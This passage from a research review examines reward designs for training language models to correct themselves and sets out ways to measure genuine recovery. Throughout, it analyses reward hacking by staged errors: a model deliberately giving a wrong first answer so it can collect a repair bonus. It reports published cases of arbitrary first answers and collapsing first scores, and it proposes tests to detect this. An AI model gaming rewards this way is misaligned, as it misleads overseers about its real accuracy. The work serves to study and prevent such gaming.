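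A developer can set γ to 0 when the model makes two separate attempts, but a single trace has no such boundary between the error and its repair. GRPO typically gives every token in a trace the same credit, so the error gets full credit for the correction, as it does when γ is 1. An outcome reward is also no higher when the model is right early in the trace. If the model is sure to repair an error, any positive bonus for recovery therefore means that making the error increases its reward, whereas the two-attempt reward with γ at 1 needs α above 1 for this to happen.

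### A published reward that pays for erring first

*M3-AD* (2026) describes a reward with this problem. The task is to inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. The model makes a first decision, normal or defective, and can then write a reflection before its final decision. Besides rewards for format and accuracy, it gets a reward for the effect of the reflection:

- +1 if a wrong decision becomes right
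- −1 if a right decision becomes wrong
- −0.5 if the reflection leaves a right decision right or a wrong one wrong
- 0 if there is no reflection

Training applies GRPO to the whole output, so this reward also trains the first decision. With only two possible decisions, the model can easily stage an error by writing the opposite of its best answer and then switching. If its best answer is right with probability *p*, the reflection reward averages *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. At 80% this is +0.6, compared with 0 for giving the same answer without a reflection, even though the final decision is equally accurate.

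The training data may make this pattern easier to find. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates examples that include wrong first decisions followed by corrections, and the training does not mask the wrong decisions.

The reported results don't show whether the trained models stage errors. Accuracy was higher after reflection than before it, especially for machined parts and electronic components, but either genuine or staged corrections would produce this. In one published example, the model first labels a component normal, then identifies a bent pin and changes its decision. The text alone can't show whether the first decision was a genuine mistake.

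Final accuracy is also inconclusive. For the smaller of two models, adding the reflection reward to the accuracy and format rewards together raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%. But adding it to the accuracy reward alone lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 74.3%, and adding it to the format reward alone lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 75.6%.

*M3-AD* also compares four versions of the reflection reward, all of which give +1 for a correction. The three versions without a penalty for ineffective reflection tended to produce redundant reflections. The adopted version's −0.5 penalty discouraged these, but it also increased the advantage of staging an error over checking a correct decision. In this version, the reward for a correction is 1.5 higher than for a reflection that changes nothing. The difference was 0.5 in two of the other versions, which gave +0.5 for such a reflection.

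### Potential-based shaping

Rewards for progress caused a similar problem long before language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for moving closer. There was no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward each time it headed back towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and proposed a safe one. It starts from a potential, Φ, which is a number for each state, such as the distance to the goal with a minus sign. For a move from state *s* to state *s*′, the added reward is

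γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Moving closer earns reward and moving away loses it, so going in a circle earns almost nothing. Over a whole run, the potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted total depends only on the starting state, so adding this reward can't change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

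Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of reward on an agent that crosses a small grid with walls or lava. One version rewarded every move that brought the agent closer to the goal and did not penalize moves away. They calculate that stepping back and forth between two squares could yield about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task.

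A potential based on the shortest path helped agents learn faster on the lava grid, but some agents with a narrow view still got stuck in loops on another grid. As the paper's title suggests, potential-based shaping keeps the best behaviour the same but does not ensure training will find it.

SCoRe's bonus, α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), looks like a difference in potential, with α*r* as the potential of an answer. What is missing is the payment for the first step, from no answer to a first answer, which would be α*r*₁. With this payment, the bonuses add up to

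α*r*₁ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) = α*r*₂

With γ at 1, the credit for the first attempt is then *r*₁ + (1 + α)*r*₂. When α is 10, two right answers earn 12, and a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. A right first answer is now always worth 1 more than a wrong one with the same second answer, so there is no incentive to stage an error. (The strict form of shaping would set the potential to zero at the end and take back the remaining α*r*₂. Leaving it in only gives the second answer more weight.)

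The extra reward does not weaken the training of the second attempt. The first answer is already fixed when the model writes its second, so *r*₁ can't affect which second answer is better. For the same reason, when γ is 0, the α*r*₁ that SCoRe subtracts cancels out of the average update to the second attempt. SCoRe's bonus then has the same average effect on that update as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11.

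A similar reward could work within a trace if the potential were the estimated chance of reaching the right answer. An error that lowers this chance from 80% to 30% would subtract 0.5 from the reward, and the repair would add 0.5 back. If only increases were rewarded, each error and repair would give the model a net 0.5, and it could keep repeating them, as the cyclist did by riding in circles. However, developers may update the estimate during training, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not change over time.

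### Learning the words without the repair

A staged error contains a real mistake and a real correction, whereas in hollow reflection the model writes as if it were rechecking its work but doesn't find or fix anything. Rewarding marker words such as "wait" directly encourages hollow reflection, because the model can earn the reward without checking.

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, used such a reward for a limited purpose. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to write shorter traces. A bonus for short responses made the model almost stop reflecting on easy problems. On GSM8K, the average distance between marker words grew from 105 to 814 tokens. To prevent this, they added the reward

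min(0, *D* ÷ *D*₀.₂ − 1)

where *D* is the density of the words "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" in the response, and *D*₀.₂ is the density that 20% of the training responses fall below. A response with half of that density loses 0.5, and one with no marker words loses 1. Words above the threshold earn nothing, and several close together count as one. The reward therefore sets a minimum without paying for endless repetition. Below the minimum, though, an empty "but" is worth as much as one that begins a repair.

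Deng and colleagues also changed the length bonus so that only right answers could receive it. In the original version, a wrong answer could receive up to 0.5 for being short. With both changes, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 82.1%, up from 80.4% before training, and it used 28% fewer tokens. With the original length bonus and no reward for marker words, it used 43% fewer tokens than before training, but accuracy fell to 76.9%.

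Another approach is to judge what the reflection accomplishes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, score each trace from 0 to 10 in roughly this way:

- 0 to 2 for a false reflection, which rejects a right step or confirms a wrong one
- 3 to 5 for a superficial one, such as repeating the same wrong reasoning
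- 6 to 8 for finding and fixing a real error
- 9 or 10 for a deeper contribution, such as verifying the answer by a different method

This reduces the reward for hollow reflection if the judge is accurate, but it does much less to discourage staged errors. If a model writes 5 × 2 = 12 on purpose and then corrects it, the reflection truthfully describes a real error and deserves a score of 6 to 8 under these rules. The judge receives only the text, so it cannot determine why the model made the error. The model does have an alternative to staging errors, since it can score 9 or 10 by checking correct work in a new way.

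Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on the models' own critiques, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Reinforcement learning with the judge's score and the outcome reward then raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 61.7% to 65.1%.

The judge's contribution is less clear. In a comparison using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME, accuracy levelled off at about 42% to 44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. But the paper's main results give 44.2% for the model trained with both, so the peak may overstate the benefit.

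They also report a higher "effective reflection ratio", which is the share of reflection words that appear in correct responses. This is weak evidence of better reflection because the ratio tends to rise with accuracy. If every response contained the same number of these words, the ratio would equal the accuracy.

In a more direct test, the 7-billion-parameter model reviewed another model's answers to the 30 AIME problems. It corrected 9 of the 23 wrong answers and made 1 of the 7 right answers wrong. Before any of this training, it had corrected 1 and made 2 wrong. The reviewer could not have staged the errors it corrected, because another model made them. But it may have solved the problems again instead of repairing the given solutions, since it solved 63.1% of the same problems on its own, compared with 50% when reviewing.

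### Which safeguards prevent staging

One common safeguard is to give bonuses for behaviour only when the final answer is right. Verma (2026) recommends this in the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* for when a model learns to exploit a reward with several parts. It stops a model from earning points for reflection when its answer is wrong. However, it doesn't prevent staged errors, because a model that stages an error and then corrects it still reaches the right answer and gets the full bonus.

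A larger penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one doesn't discourage staged errors either. If the first attempt gets full credit for what follows, a model that is sure to repair its staged error earns 1 plus the repair bonus. Giving the right answer twice earns 2, and the penalty affects neither total.

A damage penalty, which applies when a model changes a right first answer to a wrong one, can make erring first more attractive for a model that often makes such changes, because a wrong first answer can't incur the penalty. With a repair bonus of 10 and no damage penalty, the untrained Gemini model's right first answers would earn 1.7 on average and its wrong ones 1.1. Adding a damage penalty of 10 lowers the average for right first answers to −1.3 and leaves the average for wrong ones at 1.1. The penalty is useful for teaching the model to keep right answers on its second attempt,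 but it should not count toward the first attempt's reward.

Restricting which text gets credit is more effective. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, the model solves problems under ordinary GRPO, and the software stores wrong answers to problems that the model solves about a third to two thirds of the time. In the second, every five iterations, the model sees a problem with one of these wrong answers. The prompt states that the answer is wrong and asks for an analysis followed by a corrected solution. The reward depends on whether the corrected answer is right, but only the analysis gets credit.

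The stored error is part of the prompt, so rewarding the correction doesn't reinforce the error. When the model originally made that error, it was being trained with a reward for accuracy, so the error only reduced its reward. Staging an error therefore earns the model no reward at either point.

This method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 58.8% to 64.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.6% to 77.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO reached 62.5% for the smaller model and 76.4% for the larger one. Giving credit to the corrected solution as well as the analysis lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 1.7 points, respectively. During training, the smaller model's success at correcting stored errors rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0%, and the larger model's from 15.2% to 31.9%.

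This method doesn't teach the model to notice errors, because the model never has to determine whether the stored answer is wrong. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so the model can earn credit for an analysis that solves the problem again without explaining what went wrong.

Training from wrong prefixes, described earlier, also prevents staging, as long as the inserted text gets no credit. Using stored first attempts has the same effect. Kumar and colleagues sometimes did this and found it particularly useful when training data were limited. The drawback is that the supplied errors differ from those the model currently makes.

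### Whether models have staged errors

A limited literature search found no documented case of a language model staging errors to earn a recovery bonus. This is only weak evidence that models would not do so, because a model has no incentive to stage errors unless they increase the reward. SCoRe's discount setting removes that incentive, and its results show no sign of staging. First attempts improved in mathematics and got only slightly worse in programming. *M3-AD* does create the incentive, but the accuracy figures above are compatible with either unintended or staged mistakes.

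The closest known case to staged errors is the version of PAG, described earlier, in which the model learned to call every answer wrong because its verdicts got credit for the second answer. The model gave false verdicts rather than false answers, but it was also exploiting the credit that an earlier step gets for a later success.

A small change to PAG's rewards could also extend this problem to the answer itself. A right answer with an accurate verdict earns 2, and so does a wrong answer followed by an accurate verdict and a right second answer, even before any bonus for progress. PAG's final design does not credit the first answer with all of these rewards. If it did, a model that could reliably repair its errors would earn the same total reward after a wrong first answer as after a right one, and with even a small bonus it would earn more.

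## How to measure genuine recovery

A model that reaches the right answer after a wrong step may have repaired the step, solved the problem from scratch or guessed. To tell these apart, a test has to use the model's own errors, follow what the model does after each one, and compare the result with a fresh attempt.

### A test built from the model's own errors

The following protocol combines methods from several studies.

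The first step is to collect errors by running the model many times on problems that it sometimes solves. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used ten competition problems that its model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The model has the knowledge to solve such problems, so ignorance alone can't explain a failure to recover. Problems that it never solves belong in a separate group. The collection should also include traces that reached the correct answer, because errors that the model successfully repaired appear only in those traces.

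Next, someone has to confirm each error and find where it occurs in the trace. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to label every paragraph of a small distilled model's traces, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. But the study counted a paragraph as wrong only if its error prevented the right answer, which excludes any error that the model later fixed. A recovery test should label a false step as false even if the model later corrects it.

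The researcher then cuts the trace just after the error and has the model continue many times. The researcher also cuts it just before the error to see how the model does when it retries without seeing the mistake. Zhu and colleagues used only this earlier cut and found that at least one continuation reached the right answer in more than 20% of failed traces. This figure depends on the number of continuations. A model with a 5% chance of success per continuation has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight continuations and a 56% chance in sixteen, so the average success rate is a better measure.

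The last task is to score each part of recovery separately, both after errors and at similar points in correct traces.

| Score | After an error | In a correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The model treats earlier work as wrong | The model rejects sound work (a false alarm) |
| Locating | It picks out the step that was wrong | It blames a step that was right |
| Repair | It replaces or abandons the faulty work | It replaces sound work with an error |
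| Final answer | Share of continuations that end right | Share of continuations that end right |

A model that notices 60% of errors is impressive if its false alarm rate is 5%, but not if it is 55%. Wu and colleagues, who tested training on synthetic errors, did not count false alarms. They also scored only the next two steps, so any later recovery counted as a failure. Scoring repair separately from noticing avoids this problem and also captures corrections the model makes without announcing them.

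### Scores that mislead on their own

Final accuracy can look good even when no recovery has taken place. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its own answer and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged every answer correct, so it never tried again. It still scored 74.0% on 150 grade-school problems, compared with 72.0% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

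Counting marker words such as "wait" measures how often a model expresses doubt, but not whether the doubt led it to correct a mistake. The count can also change with the prompt. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled model wrote "wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint about the answer.

A measure of recovery needs to report the drafts that revision spoils as well as those it repairs. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a model answered questions using retrieved passages and then revised its drafts. In one setup, revision repaired 9.32% of all drafts and spoiled 3.05%, for a net gain of 6.27 points. A second model, trained to decide when to revise, would look almost perfect on repairs alone because it allowed 94% to 96% of them, but it also allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful changes.

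Models that recover from inserted errors may not recover from realistic ones, as Wu and colleagues' Sudoku results showed. Recovery from inserted errors can also depend on a single word. In *Self-Correction Bench*, adding "Wait" raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8% with its reasoning mode off, without any change to the model itself. With reasoning on, it reached 84.3%.

### Comparing revision with a fresh attempt

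Some wrong answers would become right if the model tried again. The resampling baseline measures how many by giving the model a fresh attempt at the same problem with the same amount of computation.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 400 wrong. Revision corrects 100 of these but spoils 30 of the 600 right answers. The repair rate is 25%, the damage rate is 5%, and accuracy rises from 60% to 67%. But if fresh attempts at the 400 missed problems solve 80 of them, revision corrects only 20 more than starting over would.

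When a model tries again from scratch, it also gets some problems wrong that it first got right. If both attempts use the same settings, they have the same expected accuracy, so on average as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

| | Revision | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that become right | 100 | 80 |
| Right answers that become wrong | 30 | 80 |
| Net change | +70 | 0 |

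In this example, revision scores 7 points higher than replacing every answer with a fresh one. Two of those points come from repairing more wrong answers and five from leaving right answers alone. A model could leave right answers alone just by copying all its first answers, so only the 20 additional repairs suggest that reviewing the earlier work helped it find right answers.

Even those 20 repairs are uncertain. With one revision and one fresh attempt per problem, the difference has a standard error of about 12 repairs from chance alone, if the two outcomes are independent. Running many fresh attempts per problem makes the 80 more precise, and running several revisions does the same for the 100.

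### Matching the cost

A revision can use several times as many tokens as a single answer, so one fresh attempt may be too weak a baseline. Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods with a majority vote among independent solutions that together used the same number of generated tokens. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and Mirzaei drew groups of different sizes from these to measure the vote's accuracy at different token counts.

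Across 36 combinations of method, model and problem set, the method was never reliably better than voting, and in ten combinations it was reliably worse. All ten involved methods that had the model inspect its own output. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with *Self-Refine* and 73.0% with voting, using about 2,600 tokens per question in both cases.

*Self-Refine* also had the same accuracy as a single solution in five of the six combinations of model and problem set, although it used roughly five to six times as many tokens. Only a count of the four transitions could show whether the model changed none of its answers or corrected as many as it spoiled.

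The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and no reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for current reasoning models. With 150 questions per set, the study could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or more.

*Refining Over Resampling* divides the gain in accuracy by the extra computation used. Its own refinement method had the highest ratio on smaller models. This ratio does not show whether using the same computation for more independent attempts would have improved accuracy as much.

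### Success from different points in a trace

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (October 2026) applies the resampling baseline within a trace. The researchers took traces in which Qwen3-4B had failed problems from the 2026 AIME and cut each at ten equally spaced points. The model then wrote 16 continuations from each cut, with no added instruction. V is the share of those continuations that reached the right answer, and V₀ is the success rate from the question alone.

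The kept text is helping if V is higher than V₀, but if V is lower, the model would do better to start again. A model can therefore recover in some continuations and still do worse overall than if it had discarded its earlier work.

In the paper's plotted traces, V was high at early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The researchers suggest that the drop may mark a branching point after which recovery is difficult. The drop doesn't prove that the model made an error there, because the model might instead have chosen a sound but slow method. With only 16 continuations, each point has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so small changes between cuts could be noise.

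The length limit could cause part of the drop. In the paper's experiments, the kept text and the continuation usually shared a limit of 8,192 tokens. If a trace of that length were cut 90% of the way through, the model would have only about 820 tokens left. A test of recovery should give every continuation the same number of new tokens, or count unfinished continuations separately from wrong ones.

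*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* reports similar measurements, with 32 continuations at each cut. All five models succeeded less often as they kept more of a wrong attempt. When the first 30% was kept, V was 12 points below V₀ for the untrained model. For a model trained on failed attempts cut in half, the drop was only 3.3 points, from 52.9% to 49.6%. Both models would still have done better on average if they had started again.

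### Choosing where to redirect a failed trace

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* also presents UPTURN, a method for restarting from a better point. A small classifier flags traces that are probably wrong. A second small network chooses a paragraph break in each flagged trace, and UPTURN discards everything after it. The model then receives a new user message, "Resolve this concisely", and continues. The second network learned, without labels for individual steps, to choose cuts after which the model reached the right answer more often.

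Average accuracy across four models and six mathematics benchmarks was 37.1% with 32 ordinary attempts per problem and 55.3% with 16 attempts, each of which UPTURN could redirect once.

That 18-point gap overstates the benefit, because the average accuracy of 32 attempts is no higher than that of one. The larger number of ordinary attempts helps only if there is a way to choose among them. When the classifier chose the most promising answer from each set, accuracy was 52.0% without UPTURN and 63.0% with it, a gain of 11 points.

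Much of the gain also depends on the tight length limit. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B's ordinary attempts averaged about 7,700 tokens, so many must have reached the 8,192-token limit before finishing. With the limit tripled, UPTURN's advantage in average accuracy disappeared for both Qwen3 models and shrank from about 30 points to 7 for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. UPTURN may often help by getting the model to finish rather than by correcting a mistake.

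The learned cuts worked better than a fresh attempt, a random cut, or the same instruction with none of the trace kept. The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that the kept text itself was useful. Inserting text into the model's own trace, whether "Wait" or "turtle", left success close to V, while putting the same text in a user message raised it.

UPTURN is a good way to rescue failed attempts, but its results don't measure recovery. If the cut falls before the error, the model has no mistake in its context to detect or repair.

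### Finding the sentences that change the outcome

Resampling can also show how much a sentence in a trace affects the final answer. For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else at that point. They compared the final answers, leaving out replacements that meant nearly the same as the original. In 20 traces from a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, affected the answers more than calculations or recalled facts did.

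Searching for an explicit correction can place a recovery more than 50 sentences too late. In one trace with a clear recovery, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first expected 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a right answer fell from the 6th to the 12th sentence and rose sharply at the 13th, where the model began converting the number to decimal. The model noticed the conflict between 19 and 20 about 30 sentences later, and explained why 20 was wrong only in the 66th sentence.

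A simpler test is to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer. In this case, the test did not show that the 13th sentence was important, because the model had not yet done the calculation it started there.

Removing a sentence from a reasoning trace can be misleading if the model writes the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the trace, and counted how many removals this took. The same method could help measure recovery. If a model catches an error again after its first correction is removed, its recovery didn't depend on that one sentence.

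A failed approach can also keep harming a model's reasoning after the model abandons it. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deleted a failed line of reasoning from each of 240 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which raised the success of continuations by roughly 8% to 14%. All of these traces had ended wrong, so the harm is probably smaller in traces where the model recovered. Still, the result is a reason to test whether the reasoning after a correction is free of the error, not only whether the model wrote that it was changing course.

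### Whether the model recognises inserted text

A model that rejects an inserted error may be reacting to text it would not have written, rather than to the error. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model preferred independent or blockbuster games, so that the inserted text was not wrong or dangerous. They chose questions that a model always answered the same way, then started its response with text that argued for the other option.

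When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the text, it recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. With the most effective way of asking, it recognised 95% of insertions in its reasoning. It also returned to its usual preference after 48.6% of insertions in its reasoning, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across eight models, the ability to recognise insertions was almost unrelated to the ability to resist them (a correlation of 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models recognised the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they resisted it.

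Asking the model who wrote the text isn't enough to rule out this problem in a recovery test. In longer transcripts of software tasks, some models were more likely to say they had written successful work than failed work, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful runs. Hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also revealed some insertions. The question itself can make a model suspicious. The instructions in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of the response.

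A better approach is to use errors that the model could plausibly have written at that exact point. Macar and colleagues gave a model a fictional scenario where it could resort to blackmail, and added sentences to its reasoning that were meant to discourage this. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from the model's other traces, had no effect on the next part of the reasoning in about a quarter of cases. When the researchers instead had the model write many possible next sentences and kept one with the intended meaning, that share fell to 11%.

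Repeated sampling could supply errors for a recovery test. The researcher would choose a step that the model sometimes gets wrong, sample it repeatedly, and keep the wrong versions. Each would be the model's own error in its original context.

### Tests for staged errors

The simplest check for staged errors is to compare first-answer accuracy before and after training. Two published experiments show that rewarding later success can badly damage first answers. These results qualify the earlier statement that a search found no documented case of staging.

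In *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model marks part of an object in an image and then adjusts its marking. The score is the overlap with the correct region, from 0 to 1. If the reward were only the improvement, a model with a final score of 0.8 could raise its reward from 0.1 to 0.8 by lowering its first score from 0.7 to 0. The researchers prevented this by rewarding the first marking separately and by rewarding improvement only beyond the level of an outside system. When they removed the comparison with the outside system, the first score collapsed towards zero.

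The second is another version of PAG, in which the model judges its own answers. Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first answer but let that answer receive credit when the model's verdict on it was accurate. They report that this encouraged the model to give arbitrary first answers that it could easily and correctly judge to be wrong. Although this version rewarded noticing errors rather than repairing them, it created the same incentive to err first.

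Milder staging would be harder to detect, because training usually improves first answers for other reasons. The comparison therefore needs a second model given the same training without the bonus. On 500 mathematics problems, Kumar and colleagues' full method produced nine fewer correct first answers than their single-attempt training. This difference is too small to suggest staging, and the two versions also differed in other ways.

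The next two tests are proposals, not established methods.

One way to detect staged errors is to compare a model's first answers when it expects a chance to revise with its first answers when it doesn't. A model that makes errors on purpose to earn a bonus for fixing them might get 70% right when it expects to revise and 85% when it doesn't. But a model may also take more care when it has only one chance, so the researcher should run the same comparison on the model before training and see whether the gap has grown. The test would miss a model that has learned to make errors out of habit, even when it can't revise.

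Another way to detect staged errors is to check whether errors appear on problems that the model otherwise always solves. Genuine errors should be most common on hard problems, while staged errors are safest on easy ones, where the model can almost certainly correct them. For example, if a model used to get 99% of 500 easy problems right on the first try, about five errors would be normal. Sixty errors, nearly all followed by a correction, would suggest staging. Training can also make a model worse at easy problems, but then it would probably fail to correct many of its errors.

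Models trained with a reward known to spoil first answers, like those in the two published experiments, could show whether either proposed test works.

### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after revision | Whether revision helps overall | How many answers the model repaired or spoiled |
| Repair and damage rates | How often answers change in each direction | Whether a fresh attempt would have done as well |
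| Count of marker words | How often the model expresses doubt | Whether it found or fixed an error |
| Continuing after the model's own error, with correct traces for comparison | Whether the model notices, locates and repairs its errors, and how often it raises false alarms | How it handles errors that the graders missed |
| Fresh attempt or vote at equal cost | Whether revision is a good use of computation | How the model reached a repaired answer |
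| Success by cut point (V and V₀) | Whether the text so far helps or hurts | Why success drops, or whether there was an error at that point |
| Resampling a sentence | Whether the sentence changes the outcome | Whether the sentence is true, or whether the model could recover without it |
| Inserted errors | How the model responds to a known error | How it responds to its own errors |
| Asking who wrote the text | Whether the model can identify insertions when asked | Whether it rejected an error because the text seemed foreign |
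| First answers with and without the bonus in training | Whether the bonus made first answers worse | Whether worse answers are staged or a side effect of training |
| First answers with and without a chance to revise (proposed) | Whether errors depend on a revision being available | Whether a model errs out of habit in both cases |
| Errors on problems the model always solves (proposed) | Whether new errors appear where repair is easiest | Why the model made any particular error |
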